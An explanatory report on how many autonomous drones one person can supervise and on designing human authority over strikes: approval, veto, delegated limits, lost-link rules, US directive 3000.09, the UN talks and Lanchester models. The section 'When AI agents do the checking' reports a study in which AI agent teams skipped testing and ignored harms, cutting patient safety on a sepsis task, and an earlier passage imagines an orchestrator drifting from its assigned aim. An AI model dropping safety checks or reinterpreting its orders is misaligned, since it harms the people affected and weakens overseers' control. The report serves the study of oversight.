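Supervisors need spare time to clear the queue on a busy day, though it looks wasteful on an ordinary one. Even with eight people answering in order of arrival, the last of the 60 requests waits nearly four minutes, during which a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers two and a half kilometres. Answering urgent requests first would help if the software can identify them.

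The table also applies only if any of the eight people can answer any request. If each person is responsible for a fixed set of 25 aircraft, and all 60 requests come from the aircraft of three people, the other five cannot help. The three can answer six requests a minute, but their aircraft keep sending nearly four new ones a minute, so clearing the backlog takes about 27 minutes. To cope with the same burst, a hierarchy with fixed groups therefore needs either more people than a shared pool or a quick way to lend supervisors between groups. However, everybody in a shared pool needs to understand what all 200 machines are doing.

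### One commander and a hundred robots

The most ambitious field test of supervision was OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a DARPA programme in which two teams built swarms and tried them in mock towns at US military training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied their own team, led by the contractor Raytheon BBN, using data from the last of six field exercises, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

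The person in charge, whom the team called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset showing a three-dimensional model of the town. The team prepared a mission plan before each shift, and the commander could start a phase of it with a single signal. For anything the plan didn't cover, the commander had a library of ready-made group tasks, such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area. Adams calls these tasks "plays" in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* and compares the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and adjusts it to the situation. The commander could point to a building and let a central program choose suitable robots nearby. Each robot planned its own route, and a drone with a low battery could call for a replacement automatically.

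The commander wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks used these readings to estimate the commander's mental, physical, hearing and speech workload. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these estimates and a figure for visual workload into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a score of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as under-load. About every ten minutes they also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

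Twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable scores. Of these, 377, or about 3%, reached overload, and none fell to under-load. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, but the longest unbroken spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

That spell came on a windy day when the network kept failing as the commander tried to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles, and it had little to do with the number of robots. The highest single score came the day before, when important visitors were watching and the team wanted every robot moving at once. Many robots blocked each other near the launch area. Others came back, and the commander had to work out whether they had finished their tasks or the simulated enemy had put them out of action. During the 35-minute visit, 16% of the scores were in the overload range, compared with about 5% for the rest of the shift. The visit resembles the burst in the staffing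 example, where problems arrive faster than one person can handle them and then subside.

Both commanders also found selecting robots individually hard work. One felt "red lined" when the automatic selection was unusable. Once, this commander had to pick out simulated drones from among real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Another time, position reports were at least half a minute late, and the commander described tasking robots in those conditions as "flying blind". Starting a prepared plan made this commander anxious but took little effort. These accounts support the idea behind group tasking, and they suggest that the supervisor's workload will rise sharply when the automation that makes group tasking possible fails.

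The 3% figure is less reliable than it looks. The researchers never measured visual workload, although the job depended heavily on looking, because the headset couldn't accommodate an eye tracker. They instead used an average from a model of one person supervising a single drone, which may have hidden peaks. The noise meter failed repeatedly, and they replaced its missing readings with random values drawn from the good ones. Stress probably made some scores too high, because it raises heart rate and breathing as physical effort does. The commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the scores, but in one shift the researchers missed the only planned rating that would have coincided with a peak.

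*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a later study by Oregon State University and the drone-delivery company Wing, used the same kind of workload measure. The scores never approached overload and hardly differed between trials. The work may have been that light, but scores that vary so little are also weak evidence of how many machines one person can supervise.

### Who else was running the swarm

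Only two people served as swarm commander in the study by Adams and colleagues. Both had worked on the project since 2017, helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The results show what experts could do with a familiar tool, but are little evidence of how a newly trained soldier would manage.

In the main shifts with one commander and workload data, the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots available, and simulated robots brought the totals above 100. The simulated robots were easier to supervise because they never blocked each other. The team put its largest physical force, 140 robots, in the launch area for a shift in which both commanders worked side by side. One said that sharing the job lowered the workload, while the other said it raised it because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing near the boundary between their areas.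 The researchers measured only the first commander's workload, which never reached overload. The staffing example divides the machines by the number of people, which leaves out the extra work of coordinating.

Many other people helped operate the swarm. One ran the central program from another part of the site. Others watched for accidents, changed batteries and walked through the launch area with a device that "revived" drones the simulated enemy had hit. The experimenter relayed radio messages to and from the commander. A team member also told the commander which plans and plays to issue. This advice matters most for the claim that one person ran the swarm, because choosing what the force should do is part of command.

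The other OFFSET team, from Northrop Grumman, was more explicit about this. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, at the same exercise. They also list five roles that their team settled into over several years, each with about as much responsibility as one person could carry without overload:

- The swarm commander set objectives, made the mission plan and changed it as events unfolded, but did not directly command the robots.
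- The swarm operator turned the plan into orders for the swarm and reported what it found.
- The swarm health engineer watched the network and the robots, and fixed faults remotely.
- The field operations officer ran the launch, recovery and maintenance of the robots, and was responsible for safety.
- Field support staff recovered robots and prepared them to go out again.

Adams and colleagues' "swarm commander" is closer to the swarm operator on this list. Taranta and colleagues expect better hardware to reduce the need for field support, and they attribute the operations officer's role to the conditions of the exercise. That still leaves a commander, an operator and an engineer. With one person in each role, 174 robots is 58 per person, far fewer than 174 but still far more than people can steer by hand.

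The two teams' results support only the claim that one expert can issue the orders for about 100 robots if the robots handle routine problems themselves and other people handle much of the rest. Neither team varied the number of robots while holding everything else constant, so their results can't show at what number performance would start to fall.

### Too little work, too much and sudden changes

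Laboratory experiments are better for finding that point, although they use far fewer machines. Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) tested the supervision of self-driving cars. Twenty-four people each watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated cars in separate 15-minute trials. Every car had its own video feed on a large screen. When a car stopped, the participant had to decide whether it was stuck or merely waiting, at a traffic light for example, and pass any stuck car to another operator. Each car made a stop meant to prompt a handover about once every ten minutes.

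People did best with five to seven cars. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help that the car didn't need. Too little work can therefore cause mistakes as well as boredom, so giving each supervisor as few machines as possible is not necessarily safe. The paper's abstract reports that people could handle temporary surges to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) describes a considerable drop.

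The fan-out formula would have predicted a much higher limit, about 47 cars, given an average response time of 13 seconds and one problem per car every ten minutes. The formula leaves out the effort of checking every feed and thinking about the many stops that needed no action. Some commercial proposals would have one remote operator supervise more than 30 vehicles, according to *What is worse than a back seat driver*, a critical review of the idea. That many is plausible only if the vehicles reliably alert the operator when they need help, so that nobody has to watch them all.

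The way a machine reports its condition also affects how often people intervene. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports a further analysis of the same experiment, in which the border of a car's video normally turned amber once the car had stood still for ten seconds. Without this signal, participants intervened more often, whether or not the car needed it. They were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still. Military supervisors may likewise create extra work for themselves when jamming cuts off their machines' status reports.

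The number of machines can also change during a mission, as it does for the lieutenant whose share triples. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes with 34 online volunteers. They watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteers had to name which of four colours it was and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen volunteers saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones, with the size changing by at most two drones between clips. The other 18 saw flocks of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16.

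After a small increase in flock size, people generally rated the workload the same as or lower than when the flock had been that size all along. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier strain remained. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. When the flock grew or shrank by eight or more, these differences in workload faded, while accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

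Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, but the differences shrank instead. They suggest that a large jump shocks people into a mental reset, which is one possible explanation that the experiment did not test separately. The effects were modest, and software could usually do the job of spotting a missing drone. The drop in accuracy after large increases matters more for a commander, because it suggests that a supervisor who suddenly receives many more machines may miss things before reporting any unusual strain. The lieutenant's increase of 40 aircraft is far larger than any jump in the experiment.

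### Keeping a mission running and judging a strike

All these studies concern keeping machines at work by noticing faults, moving robots to new tasks and passing on problems. Judging whether to use force against a particular target is a different job that can take much longer, and deciding quickly may be worse than not deciding at all.

OFFSET largely removed the job of identifying targets from the exercise. Printed square codes on walls and boxes stood for hostile fighters, non-combatants, bombs and other objects. A robot read each code with its camera and looked up the meaning in a table, so a correctly read code left no doubt about whether it marked a fighter or a civilian. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more errors and add to the commander's workload, though they can only guess by how much. Earlier exercises tried live video,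 but it was of little use outdoors because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited. With the codes, the commander could run the mission without a close look at the targets, which is the first thing a person would want before approving a strike.

In the staffing example, suppose one of the ten requests arriving each minute is a proposed strike that needs five minutes of careful judgement instead of 30 seconds. Each minute would then bring five minutes of work on strikes and four and a half on the other nine requests, enough to occupy nine and a half people fully. Keeping people 70% busy would take 14 people instead of eight. If the force kept its eight people at that level, they would have just over one minute for each strike. Decisions about strikes might then become hasty even while the mission ran smoothly and the queue stayed short.

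Supervisors can also keep up by agreeing with the machine. Bogg and Birrell found that participants intervened 92% of the time when a car asked for help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. It is unclear from these figures whether participants had good reason to trust the messages or simply followed them. Helping a stopped car unnecessarily does little harm. But when the decision is whether to strike, a person who almost always follows the machine's recommendation offers little protection if the machine is wrong.

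Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that an operator's presence does not guarantee human oversight. They argue that AI agents that adapt and delegate work make it harder for the operator to understand what is happening and leave less time to intervene. They do not assess how well people can supervise such systems, partly because that requires experiments with human subjects.

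An experiment on judging strikes would have to include targets that the machine had misidentified and compare the supervisor's decisions with what the targets actually were. The researchers could then raise the rate of strike requests until people began to approve strikes they should have refused. That rate would give a limit for decisions about force, and the number of machines one person could supervise within it could be far below the number the same person can keep flying.

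## Deciding which decisions stay with people

A limit on how fast people can judge strikes matters only if somebody has decided that people must judge them. That decision comes before any comparison of architectures. Suppose a planner scores each architecture from 0 to 10 for speed, coverage and human authority, and adds up the scores. An architecture that lets the force attack with no human say might score 10, 10 and 0, and would beat one that scored 7, 6 and 6. Planners can avoid this by making human authority a requirement, rejecting any architecture that fails it and comparing only the rest on speed and coverage.

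A usable requirement for human control states, for each decision, who has authority over it, how they exercise that authority, and what a machine does when it cannot reach them. "Humans stay in control" is too vague to serve as the requirement because almost any architecture could meet it.

### Approval, veto and delegated limits

When a person must approve every act, the machine proposes an action and does nothing unless the person says yes. The communications link has to work in both directions while the target is still there, and the person needs enough information to judge the proposal. If an image takes ten seconds to arrive, the person thinks for a minute, and the answer takes another ten seconds, a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour will have moved nearly 900 metres.

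With a veto, the machine announces its next action, waits for a fixed time and goes ahead unless somebody objects. A jammed radio or a busy supervisor therefore has the same effect as consent. In the staffing example's burst of 60 requests, eight people could deal with only 16 during a one-minute veto window, and the other 44 would go ahead. Engineers could set the clock to start only when a supervisor opens the notice, but a veto would then be about as slow as approval whenever supervisors were busy.

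With delegated limits, a person sets the area, time, target types and other limits beforehand, and the machine acts within them without further approval. The machine needs no communications link when it acts, and the person may have hours to think. However, the person has to foresee what will be inside the limits for as long as they last. Limits that suited an empty valley at dawn may be wrong by eight o'clock, when families are driving through it.

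### From the aim to the abort

A force can use different options for different decisions. The order to the 100 aircraft (search the square for rocket launchers, stay west of the river, release no weapon without the commander's approval) settles some decisions and leaves others open.

A person can set the mission's aim before take-off, over a good link and with time to think, but software may still change it gradually. An orchestrator might interpret "search for launchers" as including following every one it finds, and after an hour half the force could be following vehicles instead of searching. Approval suits this decision best. The software shows a person how it has interpreted the order and asks again before changing that interpretation. Under a veto, a change goes ahead unless someone objects, so one missed message could change the aim. Delegated limits can't replace the aim, because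 the commander needs an aim in order to set limits.

Decisions about area and time can be delegated within limits, because a machine can check those limits using a clock and its own position. That position may be wrong, so the machine needs a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. An aircraft without satellite navigation whose position is known only to within 500 metres has to turn back 500 metres before the boundary. Leaving the area is a separate decision. A human veto might be enough for an unarmed aircraft following a vehicle one kilometre over the boundary, but an armed aircraft should wait for approval.

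The commander should fix the target types beforehand, in terms that the sensors can distinguish. "Rocket launcher" may be usable if the cameras can tell one from a timber lorry. "Vehicle helping the enemy" isn't usable, because it depends on what the driver is doing and why. Additions should be rare enough for a person to approve each one. Letting the system add types unless a supervisor vetoes them would be reckless, because a new type could be added while the supervisor was busy.

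**Identification.** Even a low error rate can make most reports false when the software must classify many objects that resemble the target. Suppose the square contains five launchers and 500 lorries of about the same size. The software recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 2% of lorries for them. It will report about five launchers correctly and ten lorries wrongly, so two reports in three are false even though the software classifies 98% of the vehicles correctly. Anyone who delegates identification therefore needs the software's test score and an estimate of how many similar objects are in the area. A person who checks each report could remove most of the ten lorries if the images are good and the link can carry them. A veto, rather than a check of every report, is tolerable if a report only sends a second aircraft to look.

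The decision to release force depends on more than correctly identifying the target. A real launcher may be parked beside a clinic that the commander knows about but the camera doesn't show. Requiring approval gives the decision to someone who can have that wider information, but it needs a good communications link and delays the attack. With a veto, the attack goes ahead unless someone stops it, so people could die if a message is overlooked. With delegated limits, the commander has to build the wider information into the limits beforehand, for example by drawing a ring around every known clinic, which leaves any unlisted clinic unprotected.

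People must decide in advance whether approval for an attack still stands if the first weapon misses. By then the crew may have surrendered, or people may have come to help the wounded. The Red Cross worries that autonomous weapons cannot tell wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the Geneva Conventions protect, from soldiers who are still fighting, according to an NPR report summarised in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*. One compromise is to approve, for example, two weapons within three minutes, after which the machine needs new approval. If a person instead has a veto, every notice of a planned attack would need to include a fresh picture of the target.

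Any supervisor should be able to order an abort, and a machine should be free to break off without permission, because delay makes an abort less effective and a needless one usually means only a missed target. The order also has to reach every aircraft quickly. If aircraft pass it only to their neighbours, it could take 28 seconds to cross the force, in 14 rounds of two seconds each. An aircraft may be unable to recall a weapon after releasing it, so the commander needs to know the last moment at which an abort still works.

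### When the link fails

Each of these decisions also needs a rule for aircraft that can't contact anyone. The safest general principle is that losing the link never expands what a machine is allowed to do. If aircraft gained permission to attack when they lost contact, enemy jamming or a hill blocking the signal could allow them to attack without human supervision.

| Decision | A cautious rule for an aircraft without a link |
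|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the last approved aim until a set time, then fly home |
| Area and time | Stay inside the limits, with a margin that grows with the position error |
| Target types | Add none |
| Identification | Store images and locations, and send them when the link returns |
| Release of force | Under approval or a veto, start no attack; under delegated limits, attack only if the commander wrote the limits for this case and they have not expired |
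| Re-attack | None, unless the original approval covered it |
| Abort | Break off if the aircraft's own checks fail, for example when people come into view |

Under the commander's order, the ten aircraft that jamming cut off from both lieutenants could keep searching, but the armed ones among them could not attack. This protects people the aircraft might have misidentified. It also lets an opponent stop attacks by jamming, and a launcher that one of the ten has found may fire before contact is restored. Planners can reduce these risks by authorising several people to approve strikes, so that a lieutenant who can still reach an aircraft may decide when the commander can't reach it.

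Approvals that arrive late are dangerous too. Suppose the commander approves an attack at 10:00, the link drops, and the message gets through at 10:06. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be four kilometres away by then, and a different one may be in its place. Each approval should therefore include a location and an expiry time.

### What the American directive requires

US policy on autonomous weapons dates from November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. It sorts weapons by what they can do after a person activates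 them, and these categories correspond roughly to the three options.

| Who decides on a target | Closest category in the directive | Special senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| A person can veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Needed, except for certain defences against equipment |
| The machine decides within delegated limits | Autonomous | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

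Where the directive requires senior approval, three top officials must agree before formal development and three again before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. The exceptions for defence cover bases with people in them, crewed vehicles, and uncrewed vehicles on operations. An armed aircraft that protected the other 99 against interceptor drones, with a supervisor able to stop it, would therefore not need senior approval, but one that hunted launchers under the same supervision would.

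Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specifically a person has chosen the target, so changing a few words in an order might change the classification. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. If the commander approves an attack on three launchers that aircraft 37 has found, the weapon is semi-autonomous. It is autonomous if the commander approves an attack on any launcher west of the river, because the aircraft then select the targets.

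A weapon with both modes also needs the senior approval. This affects lost-link rules, because a force that normally waits for human approval but falls back on delegated limits under jamming has an autonomous mode. Commanders in the field need specific approval to add such a mode, so planners have to decide early whether to include one.

The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get further input from an operator, so a weapon that has lost its link to the operator must end the engagement. But the directive also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets, so losing the link does not by itself rule out an attack by an approved autonomous weapon.

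The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it leaves out 80 of the 100 aircraft, even though their reports may lead to an attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that targeting software that selects and decides should itself count as a weapon system. The software connecting the 80 unarmed aircraft to the 20 armed ones would then come under review. Just Security, a law and policy site, favours tighter definitions over a complete rewrite, because people routinely confuse the existing categories.

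In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide.

The memorandum tells agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that AI is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Under a strict reading, an aircraft that nobody can contact is not controllable. A revised directive that followed this definition closely could restrict delegated limits more than the current one does.

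American targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which sounds closer to a human veto than to human approval. It also says fast wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The chapter and the official can both be right, because the official was describing the present. Anyone choosing an architecture meant to last ten years has to consider both the present and the future.

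How closely projects follow the existing guidance is also unclear. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval must have a monitoring regime before it enters service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials on ten military AI projects about their work, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The GAO asked about only ten of more than 300 projects, and of those ten, some were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

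### Human judgment and meaningful human control

The Cove, an Australian Army forum, compares the American phrase with the British "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These differences in wording can lead engineers to build different forces, because a person can finish exercising judgment before launch, whereas control normally means being able to influence an action while it is happening.

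Suppose a commander spends two hours with maps, lawyers and recent images, sets limits, and launches 20 armed aircraft that keep radio silence until they return. American officials could find that the commander exercised an appropriate level of judgment over the use of force. The design fails a demanding reading of meaningful human control, however, because nobody can see what the aircraft are doing or stop them. It would need either relay aircraft and a reliable way to abort, or limits so narrow that the commander could predict almost every strike, such as confining the attack to one road for 20 minutes. Relay aircraft add cost and depend on radio, and narrow limits reduce what the force can do.

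The wording leaves open how closely people must be involved. "Appropriate" judgment over a strike in a town might require a person to approve each target, and involvement that suits the context might be light when a ship is shooting down missiles on the open sea. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the American directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns and found that it had not changed radically since 2012.

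Swarms make both phrases harder to apply. The chair of UN expert talks in 2016 wrote in a summary, which UNIDIR quotes, that it was unclear how meaningful human control over the use of force could be maintained with swarms. UNIDIR's researchers conclude that human involvement has to shift from the single robot to the swarm as a whole. The commander would then exercise control by giving the order, setting the limits and being able to abort. That seems reasonable if the commander can predict roughly what the force will do within those limits. It seems less reasonable when coordination is emergent, because UNIDIR also points out that there is no general method for working out a group's behaviour from the rules its individual robots follow.

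### The UN talks and the US–China understanding

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report sets out "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to turn these elements into a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

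CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with members agreeing only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, leaving open whether it would be binding. According to Banner and Backbone, the chair had proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding one. The final text kept the chair's two-year timeline but dropped the word "negotiate". The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members could block an agreement in 2028 too.

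The ordinary law of war applies in the meantime, and according to Prompt Media, the UN holds that states and people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. Planners choosing an architecture now don't know what rules it will have to meet in 2028. If those rules are stricter, a force that can switch from acting within delegated limits to requiring human approval could more easily meet them.

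The understanding between the United States and China is vaguer still. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. It also reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, it requires little, because "involved" covers a person who set the limits the day before as well as one who approves every strike.

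### Human approval at speed

These rules leave open whether approval protects anyone when there are hundreds of strikes a day. One side argues that approval becomes a formality. Prompt Media describes the danger of operators automatically approving a computer's recommendations and losing any real control over the decision. The people supervising self-driving cars in Bogg and Birrell's experiment may have been doing this.

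The American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the main recent example of rapid target approval. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The time people had for each decision can't be calculated from that rate without knowing the number of teams and the share of targets prepared in advance. Thirty teams working in parallel, for example, would have had 43 minutes for each target, and planners may have prepared many targets before the war.

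One strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

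If the press accounts are right, slower approval might not have saved the children. Someone working from an old picture can make the same mistake in an hour as in a minute, unless they use the time to get a newer picture. The reported warnings matter more for the choice of architecture, because they would mean that somebody had relevant information that either didn't reach the people who could stop the strike or didn't change their minds.

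The other side of the dispute argues that limits set beforehand can be real control, and perhaps better control. A commander setting them has time to consult lawyers, look at several sources and rule out whole neighbourhoods, which is impossible in a one-minute approval. They also argue that waiting gets people killed. If a launcher needs five minutes to fire and approval to strike it takes six, the rockets are launched before the strike is approved. Under a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones, commanders should similarly weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. However, the memo concerns permission to field and use the systems, not the approval of each shot.

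Delegated limits wouldn't correct outdated information either. If a map still shows a building as part of a base, a limit confining attacks to the base will allow an attack on that building. People also make serious mistakes. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) uses a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan to argue for human judgment, but its title describes such a mistake.

Much of the disagreement depends on how well a commander can know in advance what will be inside the limits. A commander can know a great deal when missiles are approaching a ship, and seconds matter there. Much less is predictable in a town during the day, so limits are a poor substitute for looking at what is there. The disagreement also depends on whether the people who approve strikes ever refuse a bad one. If they almost never do, requiring their approval delays strikes without protecting anyone.

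### When AI agents do the checking

Commanders could use AI agents to check proposals before a person sees them, but agents in teams can neglect checks that a single agent would make. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using the same civilian tasks. In one task, a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight programmers had to write a program that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

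With the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with the next two models and about five points or less with the weakest two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to discover the harm, and to try to fix it once they had discovered it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles, where the most capable model had the smallest gap.

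Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety or requiring them all to report concerns to the manager. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

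All five models came from Anthropic, and writing a program is very different from searching a battlefield, so military planners can learn little from the size of the gap and more from how the failure arose. In the force of 100, ten group leaders could each check their own strip and all fail to notice that two groups are about to attack the same vehicle. Somebody, preferably a person, should be responsible for checking the whole force and have the authority to stop any part of it.

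### Measuring oversight

A requirement for human authority is useful only if a study can find out whether an architecture meets it. Researchers can record five things in a simulation with human supervisors, a wargame or a live trial:

- **Time per decision** runs from the moment a person opens a request to the moment they answer, with the wait in the queue recorded separately. Averages can mislead. Nine strike decisions of 20 seconds and one of 17 minutes average two minutes.
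- **Information seen** means the images, maps and warnings that the person actually opened before answering, and how old each one was. An outdated picture would show up here even if the person took plenty of time.
- **Errors caught** is the share of wrong proposals that the person refused, alongside the share of correct ones that they refused by mistake. If five proposals in 100 are wrong, a person who approves everything is right 95% of the time and catches nothing. Researchers usually have to plant errors to get enough of them.
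- **Time to abort** runs from the order to the moment the last machine breaks off. The record should include any machines that the order never reached and any weapons that were already beyond recall.
- **Acts outside the limits** include entering a forbidden area, attacking the wrong type of target and acting on an expired approval, with the link working and with it cut. A clean record needs many trials to mean much. If such an act happened in one mission out of 100, a series of 300 independent missions would still have about a 5% chance of showing none.

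## Comparing architectures with mathematical models

An analyst can use a model of a few equations to try hundreds of values for decision delay, losses or the number of links, and drop weak options before paying for anything more detailed.

### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov independently described a battle with a pair of equations, and some wargame tools still use versions of them to calculate losses. Call the numbers of working machines on the two sides B (Blue) and R (Red). Blue's effectiveness, b, is the number of Red machines that one Blue machine destroys per minute, and r is the same figure for Red. Then:

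dB/dt = −r × R

dR/dt = −b × B

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two forces change. Each force shrinks in proportion to the number of opponents firing at it.

Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, show that one quantity stays constant during the battle. B² changes at a rate of 2B × dB/dt, which is −2r × B × R, and R² changes at −2b × B × R. Multiplying the first rate by b and the second by r makes them equal, so the difference between the two quantities never changes:

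b × B² − r × R² = constant

Blue wins if the constant is positive and Red wins if it is negative. Because the formula squares the number of machines but not their effectiveness, a force with twice as many machines can match one whose machines are four times as effective.

Suppose Red and Blue each have 100 equally good machines, each able to destroy 0.1 opponents a minute, but Blue's machines have to wait for decisions. The delay cuts Blue's rate to 80% of Red's, or 0.08. The constant is then 0.08 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −200. When Blue has no machines left, 0.1 × R² must equal 200, so R, the number of Red machines left, is √2,000, or about 45. Red takes about 16 minutes to destroy all of Blue.

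Even a short delay can have this effect. If a machine takes four minutes over each attack, one more minute of waiting stretches the cycle to five and cuts its rate of attack to 80% of what it was. Blue would need 112 machines to make up for the loss.

The same equations can be used to compare other faults in an architecture. If Blue is fully effective but Red opens fire one minute earlier, Red destroys ten machines before Blue replies, and about 44 of Red survive. This single delay does Blue nearly as much harm as a delay in every attack. If jamming splits Blue into two groups of 50 and Red fights them one after the other, about 71 of Red survive, even though each Blue machine remains fully effective. In this model, an architecture that lets jamming split the force is worse than one that is 20% slower.

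### What the square law leaves out

The law assumes that every machine can fire at any opponent, switches to a new target as soon as the last one is destroyed, and never retreats or runs out of ammunition. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also lists the assumptions that the two forces fight in isolation, without reinforcements, and that their effectiveness stays constant. Few of these assumptions suit 100 aircraft that are still looking for their targets.

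If each side knows only roughly where the other is and fires into the area, losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters. The constant then becomes b × B − r × R, without the squares. Blue's 20% handicap would leave Red with 20 survivors instead of 45.

Real battles fit neither version of the law well. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, describes a statistical test in which an analyst named Willard fitted an exponent to battle data. The exponent should have been 0 for battles that followed the square law, 1 for area fire and in between for a mixture, but the fitted values fell outside that range. The law is therefore a poor way to forecast how many machines will survive. It is more useful for finding which faults matter most if its assumptions roughly hold.

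The law also has no term for unlawful or mistaken attacks. It counts only Blue and Red machines, so a strike on a lorry full of civilians changes neither number. Suppose one version of Blue checks every target and loses 20% of its effectiveness to the delay. Another version attacks at once, but a fifth of its attacks hit something that isn't a Red machine. Both are 80% effective, so they get the same result. To distinguish them, an analyst has to add harm to civilians separately, as *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025) does with a function for collateral damage.

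Even among military results, the best choice depends on what the analyst counts. Slavík and Švígler prove that sending forces where they destroy the most opponents can mean winning no battles. For example, Red might have 100 machines in one place and 50 in another, against 95 equally effective Blue machines. If Blue sends all 95 against the larger group, it destroys about 69 machines but loses the battle. If it sends 50 against the smaller group and 45 against the larger, it destroys only about 61 but wipes out the smaller group.

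### Decision cycles on a network

Lanchester's equations represent the command architecture only through its effect on b and r. In *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023), a study funded by Australia's defence department, Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues try to calculate those values from the network of decision-makers. They combine Lanchester's law with the Kuramoto–Sakaguchi model, which describes how linked oscillators synchronise.

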